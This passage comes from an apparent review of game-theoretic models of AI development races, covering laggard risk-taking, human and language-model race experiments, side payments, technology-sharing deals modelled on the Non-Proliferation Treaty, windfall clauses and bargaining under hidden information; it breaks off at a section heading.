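In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and the laggard may catch up by luck. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. A state that knows more can get the same performance with less risk, and one that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing to a rival lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

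Suppose a laggard is almost certain to lose if it waits. It could instead deploy a crude version now, with a 20% chance of winning, a 30% chance of disaster and a 50% chance that nothing happens and it loses later. These numbers are illustrative, as are the values of 0 for winning and −1 for disaster. If losing is worth −0.7, waiting is worth about −0.7 and gambling is worth −0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.65, so the laggard gambles. If losing is worth −0.5, gambling is worth −0.55, so it waits.

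If the bitter laggard catches up, it can compete more safely, perhaps by deploying a version that works just as well but carries only a 1% risk of disaster. The milder laggard was doing nothing dangerous before, so catching up may lead it to deploy and increase the risk. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, catching up lowers the shared risk when the states are highly adversarial and the laggard is already fairly capable. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it has caught up.

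The result differs from the basic model's because catching up gives a laggard a better understanding of the technology, as well as making it a stronger threat to the leader. The result therefore applies to AI only if the knowledge that makes a project more competitive also helps it avoid disasters.

A laggard may also give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites models from the 1980s by the economists Harris and Vickers in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. Giving up makes sense when staying in the race is expensive and the prize is out of reach. But skipping precautions usually saves money, so a laggard that can't afford to outspend the leader may still be able to take that risk.

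Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping a hostile laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against applying this too widely and think it may be better to reduce enmity. The gap between leader and laggard also affects which deals they can make. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that when the prize is large, a deal to share technology in return for restraint works only when the gap is moderate.

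The model also implies that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example, where one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version available to them if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is slightly higher, the laggard waits. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 18% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely. This is less of a worry between bitter enemies, who may already be deploying their most powerful versions, or when the advance is large enough to outweigh the extra risk-taking.

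### When only relative position counts

Some states may care more about being ahead than about how capable they are. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) represents a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rival's capability threatens the state.

Suppose ψ = 1 and the two states have capabilities of 10 and 8, so their security scores are 2 and −2. If each adds 3 to its capability, the scores stay the same. If the leader pauses while the laggard adds 3, the scores become −1 and 1. Pausing alone always makes a state less secure, and Catalini and colleagues conclude that competition pushes safety down to the minimum.

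A mutual pause would leave both scores unchanged, so by this measure neither state gains from one. Side payments in technology don't help either, because when ψ = 1, any technology that makes the laggard more secure makes the leader less secure by the same amount. The states can bargain only if they also care about something else, such as the money they would save or a shared danger.

A lagging state that cared only about relative position would have no reason to fear a disaster that destroyed both sides' capabilities, because it would no longer be behind. It's hard to believe any government thinks this way, but one could come close enough to take very large risks. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

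### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Pairs of players ran competing companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the opponent did.

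The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

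Neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses was supported. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% version later, and their paper is inconsistent about its effect. One caption says people chose unsafe development more often in the two riskier versions, but the regression estimates and the discussion indicate they chose it less often.

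The clearest pattern came from exploratory analysis. In a version that treats each influence separately, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were roughly 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just made one.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). But among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to make an unsafe choice again.

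The rules also encouraged laggards to take risks. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so an unsafe choice could not hurt a player who stayed behind. A player who simply wanted more points might therefore take more risks when losing, even without a special fear of falling behind. A setback also never harmed the opponent, so the experiment did not include the shared disaster that gives rival AI projects a reason to cooperate.

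### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game and recorded 60 sequences of play from each. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the two studies' teams are not independent. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

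The models reacted differently to falling behind. In games with three to five players, 20% of GPT-5-nano's decisions were unsafe when it was leading and 33% when it was last. The pattern reversed when the prompt gave it a risk-seeking personality, with 63% unsafe when leading and 50% when last.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of questions that required working out the current state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. The seven larger models may do better, but their moves alone do not show that they were following a strategy.

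Experiments like these can show that a simple race leads some players to take risks and that people often respond in kind to an unsafe rival, but not how likely a company or government is to do the same. An AI company has investors, regulators and staff who may object, and its leaders have months to think about a decision that could affect millions of people. The players also couldn't talk, pay each other or sign an agreement, so their unsafe choices are weak evidence of what rivals would do if they could bargain.

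## Paying a rival to hold back: money, technology and a share in the outcome

In the earlier example where project A had more to lose from a disaster than project B, B would gain 9 by hurrying (54 instead of 45). A could make a side payment of more than that and still be better off than if B hurried. But even if A knows the least B would accept, it has to find a form of payment that gives both sides a reason to keep the deal.

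### Why money is hard to use

Suppose A offers B 15 and pays in advance. B keeps the 15 whatever it does, so it hurries, which gets it 69 instead of the 60 it would get by being careful. If A stays careful, A ends up with −28 − 15 = −43, compared with −10 if it had paid nothing and both had hurried.

If A promises to pay after the race, B has to rely on a rival that no longer needs anything from it. A can save 15 by refusing to pay, so B expects it to refuse and hurries from the start.

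A trusted third party could hold the money and release it after checking that B had been careful. Two companies in the same country might do this with an ordinary contract, although paying a competitor to slow down could break competition law. Rival governments have no court above them to enforce such a contract. Stafford and Trager point out that without enforcement, a laggard can keep a lump sum and carry on racing.

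Paying in instalments lets the leader withhold the rest if the laggard cheats. But a laggard that stops its research falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually it can't catch up, and the leader can stop paying without restarting the race.

Suppose the laggard would give up for good once it was five steps behind. The leader would then stop paying. A laggard four steps behind expects this, so it goes back to racing while it still has a chance. The leader then has no reason to pay a laggard three steps behind, since the race will start anyway. The same reasoning applies at two steps and at one, so the deal never begins.

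This unravelling happens only if both sides can predict when the payments will end. If discoveries are rare, a laggard that is one step away from losing its income may still expect the payments to last for years. Stafford and Trager therefore find cases where instalments work, including some where a payment in technology would fail. Paying in money also lets the gap keep growing, so an unexpected event is less likely to tempt the laggard back into the race.

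### Technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager propose that the leader offer its rival technology instead of money. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in basic AI. One of these discoveries will turn out to be transformative AI, but neither state knows how many it will take to get there. Each period goes as follows:

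1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has some chance of making a discovery and a separate chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
3. If a state reaches transformative AI, the race ends. The winner receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser pays a cost.
4. If nobody has reached it, the state with more knowledge can give the other as much of its lead as it likes.

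Basic AI also brings benefits while the race continues. The states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, and the leader keeps all the benefit of any discovery that only it has.

Under the proposed deal, only the leading state does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. It doesn't share its last discovery, which produces transformative AI. If the leader ever skips a transfer, or the laggard ever does research, both states go back to racing.

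The laggard gives up its chance of being first. In return, its knowledge grows on average as fast as if it had done its own research, at no cost. It also uses only technology that the leader has already tested, so it doesn't repeat the leader's accidents. The leader faces fewer accidents and is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first.

### Why the gap has to be the right size

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 in every period. The winner of the race gets 1 in every later period, and the loser pays 4. A payoff in the next period counts for 95% as much as the same payoff now. The size of the gap then determines who would break the deal:

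| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | breaks the deal | would keep it | race |
| 2 discoveries | keeps it | keeps it | no race |
| 3 or more | would keep it | breaks the deal | race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up for the free technology, but one that is further behind would rather take the technology.

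The leader is instead tempted to withhold discoveries. If it withholds one, it gets the full 0.9 per period from it instead of half, and the extra 0.45 adds up to about 9 over time. But withholding restarts the race, which brings more accidents and a chance of losing. The difference between winning and losing is 5 per period, or about 100 over time. When the gap is two, the risk of losing is large enough that the leader keeps sharing, but when the gap is three or more, it prefers to withhold its discoveries and accept the risk.

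Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Surprisingly, higher stakes can make a deal possible. If the harm from losing is 1 per period instead of 4, then whatever the gap, the laggard would accept the deal but the leader would refuse because it has too little to fear from a race.

The effect also depends on how much basic AI is worth. A distant laggard drops out without being paid if basic AI is worth little. If it is worth a great deal, both states want their own discoveries so much that no deal holds, however large or small the gap between them. If accidents would be harmful enough, a leader may be willing to share even with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, to stop it from doing dangerous research.

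### Why technology can work when money doesn't

The laggard's threat to resume the race weakens over time if the leader pays it in instalments of money. If the leader shares technology instead, the gap between them stays the same, so the threat is as strong after fifty discoveries as after one. The laggard knows that the leader will have the same reason to keep sharing throughout.

Sharing technology therefore works better than paying money when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. A laggard that took money would soon fall hopelessly behind. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the gap doesn't widen, and the deal can be expected to last a long time.

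A technology deal is more dangerous than a money deal if it collapses. A laggard that took money for ten years is probably too far behind to cause much trouble, but one that took technology can start a close race the next day. If an outside shock could easily end the deal, the leader might reasonably prefer to pay in money.

The leader could also let the laggard use its AI through an online service without revealing how the AI works. Stafford and Trager mention this option but don't model it. Such access would probably have the same weakness as money, since the laggard would learn less about building AI and would become easier to cut off as it fell behind.

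### When one side can cheat in secret

In the analysis so far, each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also test cases where one side's actions are hidden, taking each side in turn, and find that a technology deal does not need perfect monitoring by either side.

In the first test, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive technology. It can't use its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would also expose the research. For some parameter values, the laggard does better by cheating, so the leader never offers a deal. But when transformative AI is many periods away, or accidents are likely or damaging, secret research leaves the laggard worse off and the deal still works.

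In the second test, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. The leader promises to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals, regardless of its own progress. This can also work, but bad luck can end it. If the leader makes no progress for a while, it may have no discoveries left to share when the next transfer is due. The race then resumes because the laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating or has run out.

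Neither test covers two states that can both hide what they are doing, which is closer to the real situation. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would be visible anyway, because it requires hiring people and acquiring resources. They suggest that some small-scale cheating could help, since it might persuade a reluctant laggard to sign. This suggestion depends on small projects staying harmless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that races in secret keeps the lead it builds before its rival notices, so a short period of cheating can have lasting effects.

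### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire any, and countries with nuclear technology agreed to help them use it for peaceful purposes.

The treaty began as a ban on passing nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on this ban by the end of 1966, but many of those countries objected that it would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Some had a strong bargaining position, since US intelligence had judged in 1958 that several could build a bomb within a decade. From 1967 the superpowers revised the text, and Article IV now commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

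The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model well. The superpowers were willing to share civilian nuclear technology because some countries were close to a bomb, and most of the others were far enough from one to find the help attractive. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because security guarantees from the superpowers also discouraged allies from building their own weapons.

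Historians disagree about whether there was a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, who argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it was willing to help some countries that stayed outside. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to persuading other countries to accept the treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons's research supports a later version of the bargain. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974 alerted suppliers to the dangers of nuclear aid, most of the major ones made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements.

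A more serious objection is that civilian aid spreads the ability to build weapons. Several studies have found that countries that receive it are more likely to pursue a bomb. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Aid may therefore offset the effect of membership, and the net effect is hard to measure because countries that want a bomb may also be keener to get aid. The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that the system has failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb but still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

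The objection is stronger for AI. A power station and a bomb use related knowledge, but a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. Basic and transformative AI may need the same chips, data and methods. Stafford and Trager's model places both on a single path, so every transfer brings the laggard closer to transformative AI. The deal is safe only as long as the laggard prefers the next transfer to a race. The nuclear powers also made their offer when they already had the bomb, whereas an AI leader would be making its offer before it had built transformative AI.

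### Sharing technology without slowing down

Stafford and Trager's deal slows the race because the laggard stops its own research. If rivals share technology and both keep researching, the race may speed up. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) argues that two projects that pool computing power and data will both deploy sooner, which leaves less time for safety research.

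Kapelko's remedy is an independent matchmaker that would arrange these exchanges, charge a fee equal to the expected harm from earlier deployment, and spend the money on safety research. Projects would join voluntarily because finding a partner and negotiating a deal themselves would cost more than the fee. Kapelko admits that the scheme fails if the research it funds also makes AI more capable.

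The projects may also be unable to afford the fee. In Kapelko's equations, two equal projects gain from the exchange only if each is worth more than λ*e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>*D*/*g*, where *e* is the mathematical constant (not enmity), *D* is the cost of a disaster, *t* is the time spent on safety research, λ is how fast that research reduces the risk, and *g* is the growth rate of a project's value. If λ is 0.5 a year, *t* is five years and *g* is 10% a year, the remaining risk of disaster is 8%, and each project has to be worth at least 41% of the cost of the disaster. That may be realistic for a serious but limited accident, but no company is worth anywhere near 41% of the cost of a global catastrophe.

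Sharing everything immediately could have the opposite effect from sharing a little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that cannot get ahead of each other because they immediately publish every capability finding. They slow down to the pace that is best for the group, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6%. But the model assumes full publication and doesn't explain why a leader would agree to it. Delayed releases, private research and foreign readers would weaken the effect.

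### Promising a share of the prize

Projects can also agree that the winner will give something up after the race, instead of making payments during it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known proposal of this kind. AI firms would commit in advance to donate a significant part of their profits from transformative AI, but only if those profits exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that US corporate law permits this commitment. A firm that thinks such large profits are unlikely gives up little by signing.

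The money can act as a side payment even though it would go to good causes and not to the other firms. A losing firm may prefer that the winner give away half its profits rather than keep them all.

The basic model can be extended to show how much safety a promise like this would add, though the extension below is a new derivation, not a published result. Suppose no project knows any project's capability, including its own, and they all promise that the winner will give up something worth *x* to itself and *y* to each loser. A safe win is then worth 1 − *x* to the winner instead of 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* + *y* to a loser instead of 1 − *e*.

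The equilibrium comes from the same balancing of gain and cost as in the basic model. A project that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε now gains *s*(*e* − *x* − *y*) in each extra race it wins, for an expected gain of ε*s*(*e* − *x* − *y*)/μ, and the cut costs it ε(1 − *x*)/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*s* = μ(1 − *x*)/[*n*(*e* − *x* − *y*)], or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

If *x* + *y* is at least as large as *e*, projects no longer gain by winning and are fully safe.

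With two projects, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 without a promise. At this μ, dropping all precautions helps a project as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. If the projects promise that the winner will give up 0.2 and the loser will gain 0.2, the safety level rises to 0.8/(2 × 0.6) = 0.67, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 33%. At μ = 1.5, the value in most of the earlier examples, the same promise makes both projects fully safe.

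| Promise (two projects, *e* = 1, μ = 1) | Winner gives up, *x* | Loser gains, *y* | Risk of disaster | Each project's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Winner destroys part of the prize | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Half of the gift is wasted | 0.2 | 0.1 | 43% | 0.26 |
| Loser gets the full value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 33% | 0.33 |
| Cheap concession that the loser values | 0.05 | 0.4 | 14% | 0.58 |

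Both projects do better with the promise than without it, except when the gift is worth nothing to the loser. At an enmity of 1, shrinking the winner's prize has no effect on safety by itself, because it reduces both the temptation to win and the incentive to protect a safe win, and the two effects cancel out. A tax on the winner would therefore not affect safety in this case unless the loser cared about how the government spent the money.

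*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also suggests that sharing the prize would reduce risk. In its model, if three labs agree to split half of the prize equally, the part they still compete for falls from half of the industry's total value to a quarter, and the risk falls from 75% to 48.7%. The 75% baseline is an assumption, so the size of the fall is only illustrative.

### When the leader already knows it is ahead

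Bova and colleagues show that a project that expects to win often has a reason to share. In their model of the Windfall Clause, the winner donates a fraction of the prize, and "donation enmity" measures how bad a firm thinks the donation is, on the same scale as enmity toward a rival. If nobody knows who is ahead, the model gives the same safety level as the formula above. For example, a pledge of 40% of the prize with a donation enmity of 0.5 corresponds to *x* = *y* = 0.2.

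In the earlier race with public capabilities, a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader got 0.6 and the laggard 0.3. An agreement to be fully safe would not hold there, because the laggard would gain by overtaking.

Now suppose both have pledged 53% of the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.4. The leader can be fully safe and gets 0.79. The laggard gets 0.55 by staying behind. If it overtakes, it has to give away 53% of a riskier prize, so it gets at most 0.55. The laggard no longer has a reason to break the agreement, and both projects are better off than in the race.

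Bova and colleagues find that the smallest pledge that guarantees full safety is also the best one for the leader. It exists as long as donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + *s*), which is 0.625 here, where *s* is the leader's safety level without a pledge. A leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing from a pledge, but then the model has no danger to remove.

Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Suppose two firms don't yet know who will be ahead but expect to find out during the race. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 1.5, each expects only about 0.24 from the race. They would rather pledge the entire prize, even to causes they consider three-quarters as bad as a disaster. Real shareholders would surely be harder to convince, especially if they thought the risk of disaster was small.

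A firm might also hope to benefit from a safer race without signing. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor joins. But then any firm could block it by refusing to join, including a firm that doesn't believe in the danger.

### A share for whoever comes second

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) studies a promise to pay the loser directly. Two projects watch the value of AGI, *V*, rise over time, and each decides when to deploy. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster in which each project loses *D*. The first to deploy gets a share 1 − *f* of the value, and the second gets *f*.

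Tan assumes that a project can't prevent a disaster by stepping back, because its rival will deploy at the same level of risk. The cost of a disaster is then the same whether a project goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A project prefers to go first once *V* exceeds

*I*/[*s*(1 − 2*f*)],

but it can expect to gain from doing so only once *V* exceeds

[*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*]/[*s*(1 − *f*)].

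Suppose *I* = 10, *s* = 0.8 and *D* = 100. If the losing project gets nothing, each project will rush to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although doing so has a negative expected payoff until AGI is worth 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Giving the losing project a larger share shrinks this region, which disappears at *f* = 0.4, when both thresholds are 62.5. The share needed to eliminate the region approaches one-half as the disaster gets worse.

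In the earlier stag hunt, a large enough fear of disaster could make both projects careful, because a careful project lowers the total risk. Fear can't do this in the race Tan looks at, which is already under way and in which the rival will deploy regardless. Where a project can still influence its rival, a smaller share in the outcome might be enough.

Tan also shows why some projects would be hard to pay off. A project that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose each project in the example thinks its own AI is 80% safe and its rival's only 70% safe. Tan's equations then imply that each prefers to go first at any positive value of *V*, even if the loser gets 40%. Such a project might accept a deal that let it check the winner's safety precautions, but a larger share of the money would be less likely to persuade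 it.

### Trading values

Rivals with different aims may be able to offer each other something better than money. The philosopher Toby Ord calls an exchange "moral trade" when the people making it have different moral views and both sides think it makes the world better. In an AI race, two projects could agree that the winner's AI will also serve the loser's aims.

The winner can do this without giving up much when the two sides care about different things. A winning government might lose little by guaranteeing its rival's borders and political independence, while the rival might care about that more than about any share of the profits. In the table above, a concession that lowers the winner's payoff by 0.05 and raises the loser's by 0.4 cuts the risk to 14%. A transfer that lowers the winner's payoff by 0.2 and raises the loser's by the same amount leaves the risk at 33%.

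Bostrom has proposed a more general commitment, the "common good principle", that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. An earlier piece also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe 2019) presents the clause as a way to put this principle into practice. A project that believed every rival would follow the principle would have much less reason to fear losing.

Broad principles are harder to apply than to sign, however, because two governments could both promise to benefit humanity and disagree completely about what that requires. The two sides also have nothing to trade when their aims conflict directly. If one side wants to dominate the other, it may lose as much by giving up that aim as the other side gains. A project that hides its real aims can also claim to care about whatever would get it the best deal.

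### Who could enforce the promise?

A winner that promised to share a fraction *x* of its prize gets 1 if it keeps everything and 1 − *x* if it honours the promise. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to abandon a Windfall Clause during the race, but this finding does not cover a firm that has already won. They acknowledge that such a firm might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

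Doubts about enforcement immediately make the promise less effective. If both projects see only a 50% chance that the winner will hand over the 0.2, they act as if the promise were worth 0.1. The risk of disaster then falls from 50% to 44%, rather than to 33%.

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the Windfall Clause could be practically unenforceable in England, because damages for breach of contract would probably not compensate for the lost donations, and in many situations a court could not order anything else. A companion post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, asks whether firms should promise shares instead of cash, since a court might be more willing to order a firm to hand over something unique. It also notes that a firm might decide that breaking the promise was worth the penalty.

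Enforcement is harder between countries. Kapelko objects that a windfall clause needs an enforcer with the power to coerce the winner, and no global authority has that power. The leading US companies have not created such an enforcer for themselves either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, contains no penalties.

One answer is to take the payment before anyone wins. Tan suggests that developers place capital with an independent custodian and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without a safety certificate. Rivals could use similar deposits to back a promise to share the gains. But a project can't deposit more than it owns before it wins, and a deposit of 50 won't stop it from breaking the promise if it would gain 200 by doing so. Rivals could also exchange shares in their companies at the start, which would give the loser a legal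 claim without any further action by the winner. A government that took over the winning company could still cancel that claim.

The winner could also build the promise into the AI itself, so that it serves both sides' aims from the moment it is deployed. The loser would need to inspect the system closely enough to know what it would do, and would need to be sure that the winner could not retrain it afterwards. An inspection that thorough could reveal how to build the system, so a leader would be reluctant to allow it.

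How much enforcement matters depends on how much power the winner gains. If the winner still needs customers, suppliers and allies, they can punish it for breaking its promise, but losing the race is then also less of a disaster for its rivals. A promise is most valuable to the loser when the winner can dominate everyone else, but that is also when the loser has the least reason to believe it. Technology is a more reliable payment because the laggard receives it during the race, while the leader still has something to fear.

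## Bargaining when rivals' aims and progress are hidden

In the deals described so far, the leader knew how much its rival would gain by racing. A real leader has to guess this, because it can't see how far the rival has got or how much the rival wants to win.

Suppose a laggard's gain from racing is its chance of winning times the value it puts on winning. Two laggards each have a 10% chance. One values the prize at 40, so it gains 4 from racing. The other values it at 10, so it gains 1 and would stop for a quarter of the payment. An inspector who toured both laggards' data centres would see the same progress in each and could not tell which would accept the smaller payment.

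### How surely a lead wins

In the basic model, the project with the highest score (its capability minus its safety level) always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, the chance that project A beats project B is

*P* = 1/[1 + exp(−*mL*)],

where *L* is A's lead in score and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how surely a small lead wins. A project with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5, and 98% if *m* is 20.

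Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which method will work and high when the new technology is a refinement of an old one. It can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project and became more willing to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute both changes to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it another reason to hurry.

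More decisive races are usually more dangerous, according to the 2024 journal version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When two projects have an enmity of 1, neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and μ = 1.5, the risk of disaster is 25% if the higher score always wins. The risk is only 8% in a less decisive race with *m* = 5.

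### Close races and lopsided ones

Now suppose every capability is public. At an enmity of 1, a project's expected payoff is its safety level *s* times its chance of winning *P*. If it cuts *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε*mP*(1 − *P*), which is worth *s* times as much to it. The cut also costs it ε*P*, because the races it would have won anyway become more dangerous. The gain and the cost are equal when

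*s* = 1/[*m*(1 − *P*)], or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

Two evenly matched projects each win half the time, so each picks *s* = 2/*m*. For unequal projects, *P* also depends on both projects' safety levels, so the equations must be solved together. The results below are new, unpublished calculations from the model.

| Gap in capability (*e* = 1) | Risk at *m* = 5 | Risk at *m* = 20 | Risk if the higher score always wins |
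|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 59% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 14% | 0% |

As in the basic model, public knowledge makes lopsided races safer and close ones more dangerous. Greater decisiveness makes the added danger in close races much worse, raising the risk in a level race from 60% to 90% as *m* rises from 5 to 20. A project that knows only its own capability can't tell whether its race is close, so its precautions depend less on decisiveness.

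Which effect is larger depends on *m*. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6. At that value, a project with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time, so public knowledge is more dangerous only in very decisive races.

Even then the difference can be small. In the basic model, the higher score always wins, and the formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases at the same values of μ and enmity. The difference is larger when capability matters much more than cutting corners, as in the earlier example with μ = 5.

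The projects' beliefs about *m* matter as much as its true value. A project that thinks a small lead will decide the race will cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress could therefore make a race more dangerous. A project that doesn't believe the hype may still cut corners if it thinks its rival believes it.

### When the loser's system is dangerous too

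In the earlier extension of the basic model, projects take less care when the loser's safety level also counts. With an enmity of 1 and *m* = 5, two evenly matched projects in a public race cut their safety levels from 0.4 to 0.2 if the loser's level counts as much as the winner's, and the risk rises from 60% to 80%.

When projects know only their own capability and enmity is below 1, moderately strong projects become the most dangerous instead of weak ones. They take the most risk, and they are more likely to win than weak projects. A weak project now has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, since its own accident could spoil a result it would have found tolerable.

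Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the risk can become very high, even when enmity is fairly low, if both the race is highly decisive and the loser's tests can cause a disaster too.

### Rivals that looked stronger than they were

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, began partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to take that possibility seriously. Germany never succeeded, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail (Newsweek, 1947, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues).

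The fear affected safety as well as speed. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test. Uncertainty about Germany's progress only partly explains why the project took such risks, since the test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

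In the 1950s the Soviet Union deliberately misled the United States. Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

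The Soviet Union proved that it was ahead in the space race by launching the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States sped up its own programme. This casts doubt on Emery-Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the United States might have held back if the Soviets had proved their claims. They explain the American response by saying the two countries were close, since the first American satellite followed four months later. But the size of a gap is harder to judge when a government has to decide what to do than it is afterwards.

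### Making an offer without knowing the price

Hidden aims can prevent a deal even if both sides know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would lose 5 in a race and the laggard would gain either 1 or 4. The laggard knows which, but the leader knows only that the two are equally likely. The leader makes one offer, which the laggard accepts if it is worth at least as much as racing.

An offer of 4 always succeeds and costs the leader 4. An offer of 1 succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a race, so it costs the leader 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 on average. The leader therefore offers 1, and a race follows half the time, even though paying 4 would have cost the leader less than racing. This happens without a mistake by either side, because the leader accepts some risk of a race to avoid overpaying a laggard that would have settled for less.

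If the leader knew the laggard's price, it would pay 2.5 on average and there would be no races. Not knowing the price leaves the leader 0.5 worse off and doesn't benefit the laggard.

The leader would offer 4 if it thought the laggard was more than 75% likely to be the determined kind, or if a race would cost it more than 7. A leader that fears a race more is therefore more generous. An outsider who also feared a disaster could help by paying a little over 1 towards the higher offer, which would make that offer the cheaper choice for the leader.

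### Why rivals exaggerate, and why leaders hide or advertise
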